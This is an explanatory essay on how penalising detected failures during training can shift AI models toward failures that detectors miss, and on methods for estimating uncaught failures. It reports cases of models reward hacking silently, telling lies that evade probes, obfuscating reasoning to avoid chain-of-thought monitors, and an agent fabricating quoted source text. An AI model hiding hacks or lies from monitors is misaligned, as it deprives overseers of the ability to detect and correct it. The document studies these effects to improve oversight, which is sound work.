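In the lie-detection tests, researchers scored the detectors on lies the models had already produced, so the detectors could not affect which lies occurred. A detector does affect which failures occur once a developer penalises whatever it flags during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. If flagged attempts lose their reward, the failures the detector catches become rarer. The failures it misses keep their reward, so they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

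### Two shortcuts over three rounds

Suppose a model takes a noisy shortcut in 10% of its attempts, takes a quiet one in another 10%, and does honest work in the other 80%. The detector catches 90% of noisy shortcuts and 10% of quiet ones, and never flags honest work. Honest work earns a reward of 1. An uncaught shortcut earns 1.5, because it passes more tests, and a caught one earns nothing. After each round, training makes each kind of attempt's share of the next round proportional to the total reward that kind earned.

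| | Noisy | Quiet | All shortcuts | Attempts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 1.6% | 14.2% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 18% |
| After round 2 | 0.2% | 18.5% | 18.7% | 2.1% | 11% |
| After round 3 | 0.03% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 2.4% | 10% |

After three rounds, the number of alarms has fallen by three-quarters, but the model takes more shortcuts than it did at the start. A developer who counted alarms would think the training had worked. The detector is the same, and its recall fell only because the mixture of shortcuts changed.

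If the detector catches a share $d$ of some kind of shortcut, and an uncaught one earns $a$ times as much as honest work, that kind gains on honest work whenever

$$(1-d)\,a > 1.$$

With $a = 1.5$, the detector must catch more than a third of a kind of failure to make it shrink. This condition applies to each kind separately, so the initial recall of 50% doesn't guarantee that every kind will shrink.

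The developer could retrain the detector on recent catches. At the start, 90% of the caught shortcuts are noisy, and after three rounds 99% are quiet, so the newer labels are more informative about the failures that remain. But if the detector caught no quiet shortcuts, the developer would have nothing new to train it on.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the general process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $w$ is the reward weight of an attempt and $z$ is 1 when the attempt has a certain trait, then in its simplest form the equation gives the change in the trait's frequency as

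$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

For the quiet shortcut in round 1, this is $0.04/0.95$, or 4.2 percentage points, as in the table. The covariance is the same whether somebody meant to reward the trait or the trait just tends to occur alongside something else that earns a reward. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make misaligned traits more common.

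### Filtering and deliberate concealment

The effect in the example can occur even if the model has no information that a detector exists. Similarly, when a bank closes the accounts of the fraudsters it catches, the remaining fraudsters are increasingly those whose methods it misses, even if none of them has changed methods. A fraudster who finds out what the bank looks for and switches methods, by contrast, is deliberately concealing the fraud.

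Both processes leave the bank with fewer alarms and more undetected fraud. But filtering acts on behaviour that already occurs, even if rarely, and usually takes many rounds. Someone who deliberately conceals fraud can change their behaviour as soon as they learn about the detector. The distinction isn't always clear, because many small changes can accumulate through filtering until the result looks planned.

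In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering, even when asked to. This suggests they might also struggle to disguise it from a monitor. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

It also requires a motive, such as wanting to please whatever assigns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this. The test uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as its users, prefers something else, then measures whose preferences the model follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model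 Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found that the training had not made it a reward seeker. Filtering could still occur in a model that is not a reward seeker.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

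- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in a count of words, and disclosed hacks probably fell by much less. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who measured progress by how often the model wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking probably increased.

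In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the grader's view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, because hacking can become more common in training without any such penalty.

The ratio of silent to disclosed hacks rose about 4.5-fold. Filtering would produce that whole change in about 300 steps if each training step increased the ratio by half a percent, so the results don't show that the model intended to hide anything.

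In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately penalised reasoning. They used a monitor to read a model's chain of thought during training and reduced the reward when the reasoning showed a plan to hack. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, recount that the reasoning changed until it no longer triggered the monitor. Baker and colleagues called this "obfuscated reward hacking". They could recognise it because they had a separate measure of which attempts were hacks, used only for evaluation. The accident at Google shows that the same thing can happen when nobody has decided to train against the reasoning.

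### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct use of a detector. In *preference learning*, a model learns from reviewers' judgements of which of two replies is better. Reviewers who can't recognise a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. Cundy and Gleave's method uses a detector to send suspicious replies to better reviewers:

1. Train a probe on the model's activations to recognise lies, using a small set of replies with reliable labels.
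2. Apply it to a much larger set of replies. A cheap reviewer judges the unflagged ones, and an expert judges the flagged ones.
3. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences.
4. Train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

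Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers by assigning 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, an average lie is worth

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d,$$

which is less than the truth once $d$ exceeds a third. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore do better to be honest even with a fairly weak detector. In fact, models trained with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO mostly lied whenever the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. They came to tell the kinds of lie that it missed. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of the dataset's lies, lied in 93% of its replies, and nearly all of those replies scored below the detector's threshold. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the replies were lies.

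Two other conditions affected the result:

- **Exploration.** GRPO generates several replies to each question and rewards the ones that score best, so it can discover lies that go undetected. DPO, a method that learns only from existing pairs of replies, produced lies in less than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates.
- **Distance from the original model.** Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's replies drift from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

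These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model might learn to exploit a detector's gaps from fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the experiments on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the drift penalty automatically so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference model.

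When the detector caught 99% of the dataset's lies, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. A lie counted as undetected if the detector's score was below 99.9%, whatever threshold was used in training. Larger models were also more honest at other high detection rates. At detection rates of 70% and below, the trend was weak for Llama and not statistically significant for Qwen.

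Hollinsworth and colleagues found that model size had two opposing effects. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at learning that reviewers prefer undetected lies, which pushes the language model towards deception. But larger language models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the drift penalty kept them close to that starting point. The same improvement might not appear if the starting model lied more or the run allowed more drift.

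The source of the detector's training data mainly affected false alarms. Detectors trained on the honesty benchmark MASK led to nearly as little undetected deception as detectors trained on the main dataset. But at 90% recall, the MASK detectors flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a detector they had trained on other models' replies. At high recall, the detector flagged more than half of the Llama model's truthful replies.

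### The case for training on detections

A detector that developers never use in training can reveal lies but doesn't make a model tell fewer. If cheap reviewers keep preferring lies they can't recognise, training without the detector can also reward those lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a good detector can reduce this problem, at least in their setting. Expert review may not be necessary. When they penalised every flagged reply, 10% to 20% of replies were undetected lies at high detection rates, about the same as with expert review.

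But the experiments favoured the method in some ways. Every comparison paired a truthful reply with a lie, and the context always contained the facts that exposed the lie. The reinforcement-learning stage used the reward model's scores and never the detector's directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning. They measured detection rates on the same kind of lie that the models could tell in training, whereas a developer who has only caught lies doesn't know the detection rate for other kinds.

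Penalizing detected hacks tends to favour undetected ones, but it may be possible to use detections without this effect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. Removing them also prevented hacks that the monitor could not detect, presumably because the model had learned both kinds partly through the same parameters. So far, Hu and colleagues have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

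Some of the damage from penalties may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels, so the model is not trained against a detector. It made reasoning easier to monitor in a model that had previously been trained against a monitor. A developer would still need an independent way to check that the hidden failures had become visible again.

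### Detectors kept out of training

After a developer trains a model against a detector, fewer alarms can mean fewer failures or only fewer that the detector can catch. A second detector not used in training can help distinguish the two. If the first detector's alarms fall sharply and the second's do not, the failures have probably shifted to kinds the first detector misses. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring separate from training for this reason, even when the other conditions for honest training hold.

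Written reasoning is an obvious thing to monitor because models sometimes state there what they intend to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this monitoring is promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Google cites one of its own training runs as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

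A separate detector may still lose some of its value if it relies on the same evidence as the first, because training against one will also make failures harder for the other to detect. Belenky and colleagues found signs that two very different detectors of reward hacking overlap in this way. Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms from the separate detector is selecting partly for failures that it misses, although one choice among ten is much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps.

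A detector can still be useful after a model has been trained against it. Many lies from Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model scored below the training threshold but well above honest replies. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

Developers also find it hard to reliably keep reasoning out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three Claude models before anybody noticed. OpenAI investigated a similar accident of its own and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about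 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. So a penalty that reaches the reasoning doesn't always do as much damage as it did in Google's run.

A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if developers never penalise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects both changes to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers who keep reasoning out of the reward would still need other detectors, such as ones that examine a model's actions or activations.

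## Estimating how many failures go uncaught

A second detector can help show whether fewer alarms mean fewer failures, but only if it catches failures the first one misses. A developer could instead estimate the total number of failures, including the ones nobody found, but every method needs some assumption about failures nobody has seen.

### Random audits

Random audits provide fair training labels, and they also measure how common failures are. Suppose a company picks 300 of its coding agent's runs at random, and people examine every one and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

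$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

So at 95% confidence the company can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. If the agent completes a million runs a year, that would be 10,000 failures.

As with any audit, this counts only failures that the auditors can recognise. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 2%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates underreported tax by auditing a random sample of about 13,000 returns each year and correcting for what examiners missed. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the estimates for 2014 to 2016. Before the correction, the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting was $145 billion a year. The correction raised it to $278 billion. Nearly half of the official figure is therefore tax that examiners did not find even in the returns they audited.

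The IRS estimates how much its examiners miss by comparing them with one another. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) explains that the method scales up each examiner's findings to what the best examiner would have found in the same return. But the best examiner may also miss things. The IRS has not established why examiners miss what they miss, and according to GAO it doesn't know whether its correction is too large or too small. It planned to use an improved method in estimates due in summer 2026, but Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* describes those estimates as delayed.

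HMRC, the British tax authority, tried the same method but had too few cases per auditor to make it work. In 2020 it was still multiplying its audit results by factors from American audits of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The IRS had compared those auditors' findings with outside records of income that the auditors had not seen. For self-employed people and other individuals with business income, the factor was 1.908, which implies that auditors find about 52% of undeclared tax. HMRC's range for this factor ran from 1 to 3.075. Cash income often leaves no outside record, so the comparison could not measure how much of it auditors miss.

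Sample size also matters. Asian Trader reported that HMRC put the total tax shortfall for 2024–25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of all tax due, and attributed 62% of it to small businesses. About half of the small-business figure is corporation tax. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* notes that this half is estimated from random audits of only 337 businesses out of about 5.1 million.

A random sample of 337 businesses can estimate the share that underpaid to within about five percentage points, whether there are 50,000 businesses or five million. The main weakness is in estimating the amount of money underpaid, which may depend on a few businesses that owe a great deal. A sample of 337 could easily include too many of them or none.

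### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works with two reviewers who search the same records for failures. Suppose the first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's failures. If that reviewer also found half of all failures, the total is

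$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

Together the reviewers found 80 different failures, so an estimated 20 escaped both.

If there were another 100 failures that neither reviewer could see, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 200 and the reviewers would have missed 120, but no one could tell from the records that the estimate was wrong.

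The estimate relies on the reviewers working independently and on failures not differing much in how easy they are to find. The failures don't have to be completely invisible for it to go wrong. Take the earlier made-up example of 400 noisy and 600 quiet failures, and let two independent reviewers each find 75% of the noisy ones and 1% of the quiet ones. Each finds 306, and about 225 are on both lists. The estimated total is

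$$\frac{306 \times 306}{225} \approx 416,$$

which is roughly the number of noisy failures alone.

If the reviewers divide up the work instead, they will share fewer finds and the estimate will be too high. But two people with the same training, or two detectors that use the same evidence, are more likely to overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. A developer who combines a language-model judge with a probe should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, unless there is good reason to think the two miss different things.

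### A sudden rise in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event makes people examine one group of cases much more closely. In 2001, about a fifth of large American public companies used the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Then one of its clients, the energy company Enron, had an accounting scandal, and Andersen collapsed. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar scandals.

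In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this to estimate how much fraud usually stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so it could not have deterred misconduct that had already begun.

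Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The share of frauds that people normally catch is then the rate of discovered fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former clients. For frauds that auditors detected, this is

$$\frac{14/2{,}404}{7/353} \approx 0.29.$$

The published totals and ratios imply the following counts for the four measures.

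| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detected by auditors | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the securities regulator | 13 | 46 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues base their best estimate on the first two measures combined, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. The resulting detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, whether or not it was ever caught.

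The new auditors surely missed some frauds, so the estimate of hidden fraud is too low. If they and everyone else exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be about 26% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues therefore present their result as a lower bound on how common fraud is.

That bound still depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were more fraudulent, some of the extra discoveries would reflect extra fraud, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But four of the measures counted only caught misconduct, and the other four were scores that predict misconduct from a company's accounts.

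They also repeated the comparison for discoveries from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. For securities fraud, though, the ratio was 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The estimate also depends on which detection rate is used. Dyck and colleagues apply the pooled 33% to securities fraud, although it comes mostly from the 168 corrected accounts, which need not involve fraud. Using the 47% measured for securities fraud itself would put the share of fraudulent companies at about 7% instead of 10%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because some securities fraud has nothing to do with accounting. One company, for example, hid that its profits came from price fixing, which a new auditor would be unlikely to uncover.

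A developer could also test a fraud detector on the newly exposed cases. If the estimate is right, about two-thirds of the frauds that came to light at former Andersen clients would normally have stayed hidden. Nobody can say which ones, but if hidden frauds look different from those normally caught, a detector trained on earlier cases should perform worse on this group than on an ordinary test set.

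### Planted failures

A developer can also test the detector by planting failures and counting how many it finds. Developers of anomaly detectors use planted failures for training as well.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, did this for AI agents that look up figures in the datasheets of electronic components. During development, a model had given correct answers without ever opening the datasheet, and had made up the text it quoted as its source. A check of the answers alone scored these runs as successes. Ye and Lin therefore built a detector that ignores the answer and applies two rules to the agent's record of tool calls:

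- Flag a run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet.
- Flag a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table.

To test the detector, Ye and Lin ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 questions. They withheld the navigation tools in one run and the search and table tools in the other, and set the answer to a correct one. The detector caught all 50 planted failures, but Ye and Lin point out that this perfect recall follows from the way they built the test. A run without navigation tools can't contain a navigation call, so the first rule was certain to flag it, and the second rule was just as certain to flag the runs without search and table tools.

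They then tried a kind of failure that the rules can't detect. The agents kept all their tools, but each tool returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 gave eight answers, all wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. An agent that searches the wrong document still makes the required calls, so neither rule flags it.

The detector also raised no alarms on 207 normal runs, but these were repeated runs of the same 25 questions. If each question is treated as a single observation, the formula for clean audits puts the false-positive rate below about 11%. The limit would be 1.4% if all 207 runs were independent. The 300 audited runs of a coding agent would also count as fewer observations if many of them repeat the same few tasks.

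Planting failures can reveal a broken detector, because a working one would catch the obvious ones. A company could also plant known failures in its auditors' caseload, measure the share they recognise, and use that share to correct the results of a random audit. If auditors find 80% of the planted failures and 40 real ones, the estimated number of real failures in the audited cases is $40/0.8 = 50$.

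That figure holds only if the real failures are as easy to find as the planted ones. People have to imagine a failure before they can plant it, so the test probably leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. The test would be more demanding if the people who designed the failures did not know the detector's rules. A person found Ye and Lin's original failure, in which the model never opened the datasheet, by reading the record of a run.

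### Public incidents

Collections of real incidents don't rely on invented failures, but they include only failures that became public. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gathered 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. It classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, manual review or complaint. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist.

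This doesn't mean that 53% of AI failures go uncaught. Somebody eventually caught all 36, or they would not be in the collection. Failures are also more likely to be publicised if they cause serious harm, give someone a reason to sue or attract a regulator. Bajaj acknowledges that minor incidents are underrepresented, and believes that the collection greatly undercounts failures of evaluation, because a flawed benchmark rarely leads to a court case.

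The true share of silent failures could be higher or lower than 53%. The figure leaves out failures that nobody ever notices, which makes it too low. But it also tends to leave out failures that engineers fix after an alert, before anyone is harmed, because those are unlikely to become public. That makes it too high.

The share of incidents counted as silent also depends on how they are classified. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999 and isn't AI in the usual sense. Developers can still use such collections to find kinds of failure they had not considered, which they might then plant or look for.

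### How much audit evidence justifies automation

A company that wants to approve payments automatically has to decide when its audits show that fraud is rare enough. Deng, who simulated how the audit rate affects analysts' total workload, also calculated how much evidence that decision needs. The amount depends on how old the audits are, because audits measure the fraud rate when the payments were made, and the company needs to know the current rate.

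Deng proves that past audits alone can't settle this. If nothing limits how fast fraud can change, the same audit record fits a current fraud rate of zero and a current rate of 100%. The company therefore has to set an allowance, $\rho$, for how much the rate may have risen since the audits. If it tolerates a fraud rate of $\alpha$ and accepts a 5% chance of error, the smallest number of audits that could justify automation, assuming that none of them finds fraud, is

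$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\big(1-(\alpha-\rho)\big)},$$

rounded up. With a 2% limit, this gives the following numbers.

| Allowance for a rise in fraud | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| 1 percentage point | 299 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 598 |
| 2 percentage points | No number is enough |

A company that considers many possible thresholds needs more evidence, because one of them may look safe by luck. In one of Deng's simulations on real online payments, 6,643 audits found 85 frauds. With a correction for the number of thresholds, the highest plausible fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the company could automatically approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. The actual fraud rate among those 2,777 was 1.48%.

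That decision made no allowance for a rise in fraud. The audits were 15 days old on average, so allowing for a rise of even 0.007 percentage points a day would have ruled out automation at that threshold.

Setting the allowance too low can lead the rule to approve unsafe automation. Deng simulated cases where the true fraud rate was slightly above the limit. With an allowance equal to the actual rise, the rule wrongly approved automation at most 4% of the time. With half that allowance, it did so up to 61% of the time, and with no allowance, it almost always did. An allowance 50% too large nearly eliminated these errors, but the rule then approved only 1.2% of safe cases, compared with 29.5% under the correct allowance.

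Deng's simulated audits never overlook a fraud that the dataset records, whereas real auditors might.
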